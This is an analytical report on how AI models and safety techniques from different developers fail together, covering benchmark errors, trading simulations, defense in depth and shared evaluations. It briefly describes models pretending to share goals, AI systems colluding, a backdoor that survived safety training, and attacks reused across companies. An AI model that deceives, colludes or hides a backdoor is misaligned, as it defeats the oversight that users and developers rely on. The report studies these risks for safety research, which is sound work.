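Two accurate models agree on most test questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often they chose the same wrong option. They used two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, 349 models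 had answered 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options. The rate there was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random picking.

Random picking is a weak baseline, however, because test writers often include a wrong option that matches a common mistake, and two unrelated models might both choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others.

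Models from the same company share errors more often than other pairs, but the size of the effect differs between leaderboards. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. On HELM, which includes the well-known commercial models, having the same developer added only about 2 points. Accuracy mattered much more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models did.

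Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend using a more refined measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement, the probability that two models give the same answer if each answer is sampled from the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The expected agreement, *c*<sub>exp</sub>, is how often two models with the same accuracies as these would agree if their answers were otherwise unrelated. A CAPA of 0 means the observed agreement equals the expected agreement, and 1 means complete agreement.

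Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 percent of questions and would pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 1.3 percent, so they would agree on about 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42, which means their agreement is 42 percent of the way from chance to complete agreement.

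Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both test collections. Near-copies released by the same developer can't explain this trend, because the study excluded those pairs.

A smaller comparison in the same paper is weak evidence that training recipes are partly responsible. A Falcon base model and a Llama base model of similar size had a CAPA of 0.04, while the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions had a CAPA of 0.17. Falcon's agreement with a model from the French company Mistral rose from 0.02 to 0.16 after instruction training. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers use similar instruction data. A Falcon model with an unusual architecture, called Mamba, agreed less with the Llama model, but its agreement also rose after instruction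 training, from 0.02 to 0.07. The comparison covers only a handful of models, and nobody tested the explanation directly by varying the instruction data while keeping everything else fixed.

Not every study finds that better models are more alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated from what 62 tasks called for. Among eight models that did poorly, the deviations correlated across tasks at 0.90 on average. The two best models, Claude and Gemini, correlated at only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.20 with the rest. One pair of models is too little evidence to reject a trend across 130, but it suggests that the trend may depend on the kind of task.

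### Questions that every model gets wrong

How often all developers' models fail together can't be worked out from how often pairs of them do. Suppose three models each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent. If all three are independent, they all fail together one time in eight. But the same individual and pair rates arise if there are four equally likely outcomes: only the first model fails, only the second, only the third, or all three. In that case, all three fail together a quarter of the time. The rates are also the same if the four equally likely outcomes are that no model fails or that exactly two fail, which can happen in three ways. The three models then never all fail together.

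*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this point and measures joint failures directly in 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and small open-weight models. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3 percent. Chen attributes the difference to a common cause that makes every model fail on certain problems and that correlations between pairs don't reveal.

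Seventeen is a small count, so the 95 percent interval for the rate is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Some of the 17 problems might also have wrong answer keys, which would make every model that solved them look mistaken. But multiple-choice tests may hide joint failures, because with enough models, one is likely to guess the right option. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, which most real tasks also lack, every model was wrong on the same 12.7 percent of questions.

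Chen's results for a smaller pool of 15 models, from nine families, can be roughly compared with the five-developer example, which assumed that a tenth of each developer's risk came from a common cause. On a mixture of standard tests, the best model was wrong on 7.7 percent of questions and all 15 were wrong on 3.3 percent, so all the models failed together on about two fifths of the questions the best model got wrong. On a harder test, the figures were 15 percent and 3 percent, so the share was a fifth. Both shares rest on few joint failures (16 and 6), but they are well above a tenth. Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families on the standard tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on the harder test.

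*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also finds little variety across 20 providers. It reports only a modest link between how differently models seem to generate answers and how independently they fail, partly because the models differ too little to show a stronger one.

### Trading decisions

There is much less evidence from models' decisions than from their test answers. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they estimated how strongly its trades responded to the price gap, the response that moves a price toward its true value. They then subtracted that response and measured whether the rest of each model's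 trading was correlated with that of the other models.

If *N* traders have remainders with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second doesn't. In the experiment, the second term was 0.010 and the variance for a single model was 0.021, so even an unlimited number of such traders would remove only about half of the variance. Nagaraj and Lee's lower bound on the risk from a fleet of AI agents arises for the same reason, but their agents all use one base model, while the models in this experiment came from several companies.

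The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models. A pair's average score on a general knowledge test and whether the two models had the same developer together explained 58 percent of the variation between pairs, and nearly all of that seems to have come from the score. Ross and colleagues conclude that two highly capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak models from the same company. If that holds in general, spreading business across several leading developers gives less protection than it seems to.

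The result is suggestive but fragile. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and the pairs overlap because each model belongs to six of them. Judging by the models listed in the paper, no more than about three pairs came from the same developer, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect of sharing a developer. The remainder also includes sensible reactions to trends and analysts' opinions. Capable models may agree more with each other just because they read the scenario more reliably, while weak models' responses are noisier.

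Whether the agreement does harm depends on the information the models receive. Ross and colleagues simulated a market where AI agents traded alongside random traders, and prices followed true value more closely as the share of AI agents grew. They then gave every agent the same false commentary in every round, claiming that the signal of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI agents trading, the pricing error became five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Each simulated market used agents from a single model family, so the study didn't test a mixture of models from different companies. But the commentary misled all three families tested, and it would probably have misled a mixture too.

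### Hard questions and shared flaws

If some questions are hard for any model, then models that have nothing in common will still tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose two models take a test with 50 easy questions, which each gets wrong 10 percent of the time, and 50 hard questions, which each gets wrong 70 percent of the time. Within each group, the two models' errors are independent. Each model gets 40 of the 100 questions wrong on average. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on an average of 16 questions. Instead, both are wrong on an average of 25, almost all of them hard. The correlation between their errors is 0.375 overall and zero among questions of the same difficulty.

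Real tests don't come with reliable difficulty labels, so researchers estimate difficulty from the results. They fit a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and often also on how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Then they subtract the predicted chance from the actual result and check whether the differences are correlated across AI models.

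Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, adjusted for item difficulty across 395 models and 27,842 test items. The median CAPA between models was 0.498 before the adjustment, and the median correlation of the residuals was −0.018. These are different statistics, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much agreement fell, but a correlation so close to zero suggests that difficulty accounts for most of the agreement. Zinner also tested ten models on 1,500 new questions and found a small remaining dependence of 0.068 across model families. The groups of models that failed together were almost unrelated to which company made them.

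Zinner published this small independent study on the website Future Shock with a co-author called Beacon Bot. Only about 4 percent of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare, and the published data aren't detailed enough for others to repeat the whole analysis. Academic researchers found much the same thing, so the main result deserves more weight than it would if it rested on this study alone.

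Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the two leaderboards used by Kim and colleagues, who included Garg. Accounting for question difficulty greatly reduced the correlations, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so their measure of difficulty also captures how tempting each wrong answer is. This may explain why Goel and colleagues still found similar errors after checking for difficulty. They sorted questions by how many models got them right, which doesn't remove agreement on the same tempting wrong option.

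But the adjustment can also hide a real common flaw. In the example with 100 questions, suppose the 50 hard questions are hard only because both models learned from the same faulty reference work. The numbers would be the same, and the adjustment would again reduce the correlation to zero. Jo and colleagues demonstrate the problem by analyzing OpenAI's models alone. These models presumably have much in common, but the errors that remained after the adjustment looked unrelated, because any question they all missed counted as hard. When Jo and colleagues added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models appeared. Similarly, 40 simple statistical models of one type that predicted people's incomes looked independent until Jo and colleagues added other types to the comparison.

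If every developer had the same blind spot, the data would contain no model without it, and the resulting errors would look like the effect of hard questions. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough notion of difficulty can explain away any correlation. They conclude that nobody can yet tell whether the models on the HELM leaderboard share flaws. They do find shared flaws on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of contributors. The models there fell into two clusters, which seemed to match their contributors, model families and development pipelines better than the subjects they were good at.

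Researchers have a similar disagreement about free-form writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to a large set of open-ended requests. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the study compared its results with answers to unrelated requests. Answers to the same request look alike even if they express different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs passed the original study's threshold for similarity. Answers in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so sharing a request does not explain all of their similarity.

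### Why joint failures matter whatever their cause

Estimates of system-wide risk depend more on how often models fail together than on why. In the example with 100 questions, both models are wrong on 25 whether the hard half is inherently hard or hard because of faulty training data. The adjustment explains these joint failures, but an adjusted correlation of zero doesn't reduce their number to 16.

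*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) formed teams of agents that all used the same small model and combined their rough numerical estimates. Measured against the average error on each question, the errors of two teammates were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. But the agents in a team of 30 tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same question, so combining their answers typically reduced the error by only 1.7 percent. If they had shared no error on each question, it would have fallen by 74 to 79 percent.

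What to do about shared failures depends on their cause. If a task is inherently hard, models from developers who shared nothing would still fail on it together, so asking developers to use different data or methods would achieve little. Different data would help if the difficulty comes from shared data.

In one case from software engineering, researchers did find the cause. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same program and found that the versions failed together more often than independence would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar experiment with AI agents. The 48 programs produced 429 cases of coinciding failure, compared with about 115 expected under independence, and even programs written in different languages and by different agents failed together. The failures came from a few weak points in the written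 specification that all the agents had followed, so clearer instructions would presumably have prevented many of them. Imperfect diversity still helped, because combining several programs and taking the majority result reduced failures substantially.

### From wrong answers to severe failures

Every model faces the same questions on a test, but outside tests, developers' systems mostly face different situations at different times. The measurements therefore indicate how likely other models are to fail if they meet a situation in which one has failed. A joint failure also requires the same situation to reach several developers' systems in the same period.

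For deliberate misuse, this condition is easy to meet. An attacker who finds a request that works on one company's model can try it on the others within minutes. A question drawn at random from Chen's mathematics test would defeat every model about one time in twenty, but an attacker who had found such a question could use it every time. For attacks, the existence of shared weaknesses may therefore matter more than their frequency. It also makes no difference to the attacker whether those weaknesses come from similar training or from the nature of the task.

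Information that reaches many systems at once, such as false news during a financial panic, could also cause joint failures. Zinner's experiments suggest that the kind of input matters. Giving all models the same misleading but correctable evidence had little clear effect on how often they failed together, but instructions with a severe conflict in meaning raised joint failures about fourfold. Accidents that depend on one customer's unusual setup are less likely to coincide, even if the underlying models are very similar.

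The type of error is also different. A wrong answer on a science test usually means that a model lacked knowledge or reasoned badly. In the most feared kinds of misuse, the model has the knowledge and gives it to the wrong person because its safeguards fail. Safeguards at different companies may or may not share the same weaknesses. A model pursuing harmful aims of its own would be a third type of error, which none of the tests measured. The distillation experiments come closest because they deal with a model's preferences rather than its knowledge.

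Test results also go out of date quickly. The models that Goel and Kim and their colleagues studied date from 2024 or earlier, and Chen's newest are from the first half of 2026. If models converge as they become more capable, today's should be more alike than those in the studies. But leading models now get most questions on such tests right, and their remaining errors are mostly on the hardest or most badly written ones, so a high rate of shared errors would be weak evidence of shared failures on other tasks.

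Given these differences, a fifth or two fifths isn't an estimate of the share of severe risk common to all developers. But these figures make very low shares harder to defend for attacks that anyone can repeat against every company. Someone who assumes that only a hundredth of the risk from such attacks is common to all developers would need a reason to think that the developers' safeguards are far less alike than their models' mistakes.

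## Do shared safety techniques fail for the same reasons?

Leading developers choose their safeguards from a fairly short list of techniques. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the measures that the Forum's member companies use or study. The training methods include learning from examples of refusals, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI, a form of training on AI feedback. The screening methods include content filters and classifiers, which sort requests and answers into acceptable and dangerous ones.

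In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings. The developer then adjusts the main model until its answers score well. In training on AI feedback, another AI model replaces some or all of the human raters and judges answers by a written set of principles. Classifiers work outside the main model, but some are language models instructed to look for dangerous content, so a disguised request that fools the main model may fool the classifier too.

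This is good evidence that companies use the same methods, but weaker evidence that they implement them in the same way. Two companies that both train on human feedback may hire different raters, give them different instructions and start from different base models. A mistake in one company's instructions would affect only that company, but a weakness in the method would affect both. The Forum calls it an open question whether these training methods can reliably handle problems with robustness, the design of the training signal, and the goals a model learns and keeps. These problems look like weaknesses of the methods, so they presumably affect every company that relies on those methods.

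### Ten layers of protection

Because any single technique can fail, companies combine several, an approach called defense in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) note that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to it. The approach works well only if the techniques tend to fail under different conditions, and Dung and Mai know of no earlier work devoted to this question.

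Combining safety techniques reduces risk less when their failures are correlated. Suppose ten techniques each fail 10 percent of the time, and harm occurs only when all ten fail. If their failures are independent, the risk is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the risk is 10 percent, the same as using only one of them and ten times the risk of using a single technique that fails 1 percent of the time.

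As with failures at several developers, a small common cause removes most of the benefit of combining layers. If some flaw defeats all ten layers one time in a thousand, the total risk can't be lower than that. A risk of one in a thousand is still a hundred times lower than the risk with a single such layer, so layers remain worth using even though correlation is a reason to distrust very low risk estimates.

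### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They compare training on human feedback and on AI feedback with five other techniques:

- In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn to do better than its flawed supervision.
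- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and the combined results train a stronger system.

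The failure modes are also general conditions. Developers may reject a technique because it is too expensive or reduces performance too much. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals. AI systems may collude, for example when one should be checking the other. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model behave badly in many other areas, which is called emergent misalignment. Checking work may be almost as hard as doing it. A model may behave well in training but dangerously in new situations.

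In the table, "yes" means that the technique may fail under the condition.

| Technique | High cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Work that is hard to check | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
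| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three cheapest ways to train a model on feedback, in the first three rows, share almost all their failure modes. If a developer used all three, every layer would have a weakness under five of the seven conditions. The techniques differ only on collusion, because human raters can't collude with the model as another AI system might. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the standard way of building models, in which broad training comes first and feedback afterwards. All three techniques fit into that process without changing it, which is also why they are cheap. Developers who choose safeguards by cost will therefore tend to choose ones with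 the same weaknesses.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. According to the table, dangerous generalization is the only condition to which both are clearly vulnerable. The cost column has to be read differently from the others, however, because a developer that finds debate too expensive to use loses debate's protection even though representation engineering is cheap.

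Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory. They chose a sample of techniques and conditions and judged each pair by argument. In places their text contradicts their table. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The text also treats extreme capabilities as a failure mode of Scientist AI, which the table marks "unclear", and at one point omits dangerous generalization from the weaknesses of representation engineering. The text and table agree on the three cheap techniques, so these discrepancies don't affect the main finding.

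Two other limits matter more for system-wide risk. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and similar controls, so the table doesn't cover classifiers. They would probably consider classifiers a useful addition, because classifiers work so differently from the techniques in the table. And a "yes" means only that a technique can fail. Two techniques with a "yes" in the same column might each fail 5 percent of the time under that condition, mostly on different occasions.

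In at least one experiment, several safety layers failed together. Hubinger and colleagues, whom Dung and Mai cite, planted a backdoor in a model so that it behaved badly whenever a certain trigger appeared in its input. Human feedback, training on examples of good behavior and training against attacks all failed to remove the backdoor. Because the researchers planted it deliberately, the experiment shows that such a joint failure can happen, but not how often it would happen by accident.

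### The same layers at several developers

Dung and Mai consider layers inside one system, where harm occurs only if every layer fails, so each added layer reduces the risk by some factor. With several developers, harm can occur as soon as all of one developer's layers fail, so each added developer adds to the total risk.

Suppose five developers each use the same three safety techniques, and each technique fails 10 percent of the time. The techniques within one developer's system may fail independently or together, and so may the systems of different developers.

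| Layers within a system | Developers | Risk for each developer | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 0.1% | 0.5% | less than one in a trillion |
| Independent | Always together | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Always together | Independent | 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| Always together | Always together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A company can try to detect correlation between its own layers by attacking the complete system and measuring how often every layer fails. If it expected a 0.1 percent risk and found 10 percent, its system would exceed almost any per-developer threshold. But tests of one company's system can't distinguish the first row from the second. In both rows, each developer has a 0.1 percent risk and would pass the same threshold, but only in the second could all five realistically fail together.

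Some of Dung and Mai's conditions are more likely than others to affect all developers at once. If experts find a certain kind of work no easier to check than to do, every company that trains models to do that work faces the same problem. A large loss of capability from a safety technique is also a shared condition, because a developer that accepts the loss may lose customers to those that don't. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, depends on particular training data and could appear at only one company. A sudden jump in capability would probably happen at one developer first, which might give the others some warning.

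### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Developers might avoid joint failures just by working separately. Software engineers hoped this would work in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

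Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from one specification for a simple antimissile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students received 15 worked examples and instructions not to discuss the project with each other. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a single set might have filtered out the faults that the programs had in common. They then ran all the accepted programs on one million random cases and compared each program's 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program.

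The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. But their failures coincided far too often. If program *i* fails with probability *p*<sub>i</sub> and failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same case is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1-p_j)$$

If the programs failed independently, their measured failure rates would produce about 126 cases in a million where more than one program failed. Knight and Leveson found 1,255, roughly ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

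About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the computer's limited precision. Several others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. The shared faults appeared at both universities, and the student with the most experience in this kind of programming made several of them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They didn't think the specification was to blame.

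The second possibility would be bad for AI safety if it applied there. Each company presumably fixes the flaws its own tests reveal, so the flaws that remain might be exactly those that nobody thinks to look for.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, rejected the experiment. In *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), he wrote that the results measured only the quality of a "casual programming process" and of "classroom programmers". He argued that proper N-version programming needs strict rules to keep the teams isolated and a record of all communication with them. It may also require teams with different training, algorithms, programming languages and tools. Other critics objected that the programs were small and the acceptance tests inadequate.

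In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as its inventors published it. Some of their programmers worked 3,000 miles apart and didn't know each other, and their programs failed less often than those in the Los Angeles experiments that had reported failure rates. The critics pointed to a later experiment that found very few identical faults, but different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input, and nobody had tested whether that experiment's programs failed independently. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, which included one of the critics and used methods close to theirs, also found that failures weren't independent.

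The reply is convincing about independence, mainly because of the NASA study. But the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Avizienis wanted to require differences between teams, and Knight and Leveson had already warned that leaving diversity to chance might not work. They pointed out that hardware designers deliberately change their designs to remove shared failures. AI developers do less than either side recommended. Researchers at different companies read the same papers and sometimes move from one company to another, and nobody requires the companies' methods to differ.

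Having several versions still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. One program failed on an average of 0.07 percent of cases, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 0.004 percent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, the recent repetition with AI agents, found a smaller benefit, with average failures per million cases falling from 387 for one program to 131 for three. But these gains come from voting, and AI developers' systems aren't combined that way. If one company's model helps an attacker, the attacker has that help even if the other four companies' models refuse.

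### When different methods help

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain why separate teams fail together with a model by Eckhardt and Lee. Let θ be the difficulty of a case, meaning the chance that a program written by a randomly chosen team fails on it. For two programs written separately,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

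The first term is the probability that both models would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty between cases, which can't be negative. In the earlier example of a test with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, the average difficulty is 0.4 and the variance is 0.09, so both models fail on 25 percent of questions rather than the 16 percent expected if failures were independent. Isolating the two teams wouldn't lower this figure, because the formula already assumes they are perfectly isolated.

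Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that must use different methods, A and B, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each method then has its own difficulty for each case, and the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance between two methods' failures can be negative. If method A fails on 70 percent of the first 50 questions and 10 percent of the rest, and method B does the opposite, both fail on only 7 percent. That is lower than if their failures were independent, even though neither method is more reliable on its own. The benefit of combining methods depends on whether one works in the cases where the other fails, which Dung and Mai try to establish for AI safety in their table.

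Superficial differences help much less. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems and let groups of five programs vote. Voting achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from a mixture of models, and 24 percent when all five came from a single model. Using different prompts made little difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. Safeguards are likewise likely to face their hardest tests in unusual situations.

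Nogueira and colleagues also found that diversity can reduce reliability. The best pair of models, combined in groups of three or five, solved 97 percent of problems, while the better model of that pair solved 98 percent alone. The twelve models tested are well behind today's best, so the percentages have probably changed. Even so, a different method may not be worth adding if it works less well.

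### One technique or five

In this example, five developers could all use the best available technique, which has a 1 percent chance per year of failing everywhere at once, or each could use a different technique with a 2 percent chance of failing. The higher figure assumes that four of them would have to settle for a worse technique and that fewer people would test each one. The last row of the table assumes that one flaw, with a probability of 0.2 percent, defeats all five of the different techniques.

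| Arrangement | At least one fails | Three or more fail | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared technique | 1% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Five techniques, independent | 9.6% | 0.008% | 0.10 |
| Five techniques, a tenth of failures in common | 8.9% | 0.21% | 0.10 |

If the five techniques are independent, failures at three or more developers are almost 130 times less likely than with a shared technique, but a failure at one or more is almost ten times more likely. Which arrangement is safer depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. With these numbers, independent techniques are safer only if five simultaneous failures do more than about ten times the harm of one.

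Assuming independence is also too generous, since Knight and Leveson's programs failed together more often than independence would predict. If a tenth of each technique's failures came from a common flaw, diversity would make a failure of three or more developers about five times less likely, compared with 130 times if failures were independent. If half did, at least one developer would still fail in about 6 percent of years, and this advantage would disappear, so developers would have given up a better technique for no benefit.

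### The case for sharing

Sharing helps most when developers differ in skill. Suppose four developers each have an independent 1 percent risk of failure and a fifth, with few safety researchers, has a 10 percent risk. The chance that at least one fails is 13.5 percent. If the fifth adopts another developer's technique and then fails exactly when that developer does, the chance drops to 3.9 percent. The chance that three or more fail rises about fivefold, but only from 0.006 to 0.03 percent. For most kinds of harm, the benefit far outweighs the added risk, and it doesn't require all five developers to use the same technique.

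Contact between developers can also prevent mistakes. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used different versions of the software on its A320 and later aircraft, but Boeing decided against this for the 777. Boeing considered communication between software and system engineers an important protection against errors in the requirements, and keeping teams apart would have restricted it. Boeing did use different processors, so it chose diversity where this restricted communication less.

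AI companies could similarly tell each other about failures while using different techniques. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. A warning about a flaw is most useful to companies that use the same technique, since they can all repair it, but it can also prompt other companies to check their own techniques for similar flaws.

### The case for techniques that fail differently

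Dung and Mai argue that research should often favor a technique whose failures differ from those of existing ones, even if it fails more often. Suppose a developer's current safeguards fail on 1 percent of dangerous requests, and it is considering two additions. The first fails on only 5 percent of dangerous requests overall, but on 90 percent of those that get past the current safeguards, so it would reduce the combined failure rate to 0.9 percent. The second fails on 30 percent of dangerous requests, whether or not the current safeguards stop them, so it would reduce the rate to 0.3 percent. If the developer tested each addition without the current safeguards, it would choose the first, even though the second reduces the risk more.

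Companies also have too little reason to pay for research on alternative safety techniques. Part of the benefit of using different safeguards from competitors is that an attack on theirs fails against one's own. This protects society from a joint failure but doesn't lower the company's risk as its own threshold measures it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded programs pursue the expensive techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because private companies would fear falling behind if they did so. They consider Scientist AI the more tractable of the two. They suggest that the leading companies study how to combine debate with representation engineering, since those companies already have the necessary equipment. An alternative technique can be valuable before anyone uses it, because developers could switch to it if the common one turned out to be flawed.

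Developers could combine sharing with diversity by all using the best shared technique and each adding a different second layer. Suppose there are five developers, the shared technique fails 1 percent of the time, and each added layer independently fails 20 percent of the time. The probability that at least one developer fails is then 0.67 percent, and the probability that three or more fail is 0.06 percent. Both would be 1 percent with the shared technique alone, so even mediocre added layers reduce the risk.

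Adding different layers to a shared technique seems the best use of diversity where the layers are compatible. According to Dung and Mai, representation engineering already works with the standard way of training models, while debate and iterated amplification would require changes and Scientist AI might need an entirely different design. But the calculation assumes that the added layers don't fail in the same cases as the shared technique, which developers can check only with tests that reveal where the shared technique fails.

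## What if every developer relies on the same tests?

Developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold mainly by testing it. If several developers use the same flawed test, their models could all lack the protections they need.

### From a test result to a decision

A threshold describes a danger in general terms, such as enabling a novice to make a biological weapon. No safe test measures this directly, so testers choose tasks that an attacker would have to master, such as working out why a virology experiment failed. They often test a version of the model that its developer has trained not to refuse, give it tools and allow it several attempts. They then compare the model's score with a reference point. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, one reference point was 36.4 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. That figure comes from the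 Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares safety practices at nine AI companies.

The company then has to decide what the scores mean. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) advises companies to combine several tests because a single result is rarely conclusive, but adds that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks, which is set below the actual limit, and concluded after more testing that the model was still under that limit. Anthropic relied partly on the judgment of the official in charge of its safety policy, who drew on conversations with employees, to decide that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It also ran task-based tests but didn't base the decision on them.

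These decisions can interrupt development, and evaluators can disagree about them. OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after internal tests put it past the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's newsletter *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

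### Shared tests, evaluators and definitions

The table lists some of the tests and outside evaluators that more than one company used for its flagship model, according to the Future of Life Institute.

| Test or evaluator | What it covers | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology test | Troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | Anthropic, Meta, xAI |
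| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | OpenAI, Meta |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage by the model | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | OpenAI, Meta |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattacks | Anthropic, OpenAI |

METR also works with several companies. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), it assessed internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise.

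The developers' tests only partly overlap. Google DeepMind has its own hacking benchmark, Anthropic measures how well its models exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, and OpenAI uses real bugs from its own research. Companies that share a test can also reach different decisions. Of the four that used SecureBio's virology test, OpenAI treated its model as highly capable in biology and Anthropic applied strong protections, while Google DeepMind judged its model to be below even the alert threshold and xAI assigned no risk level. The models and the other evidence differed, so a flaw in the shared test wouldn't necessarily have changed all four outcomes.

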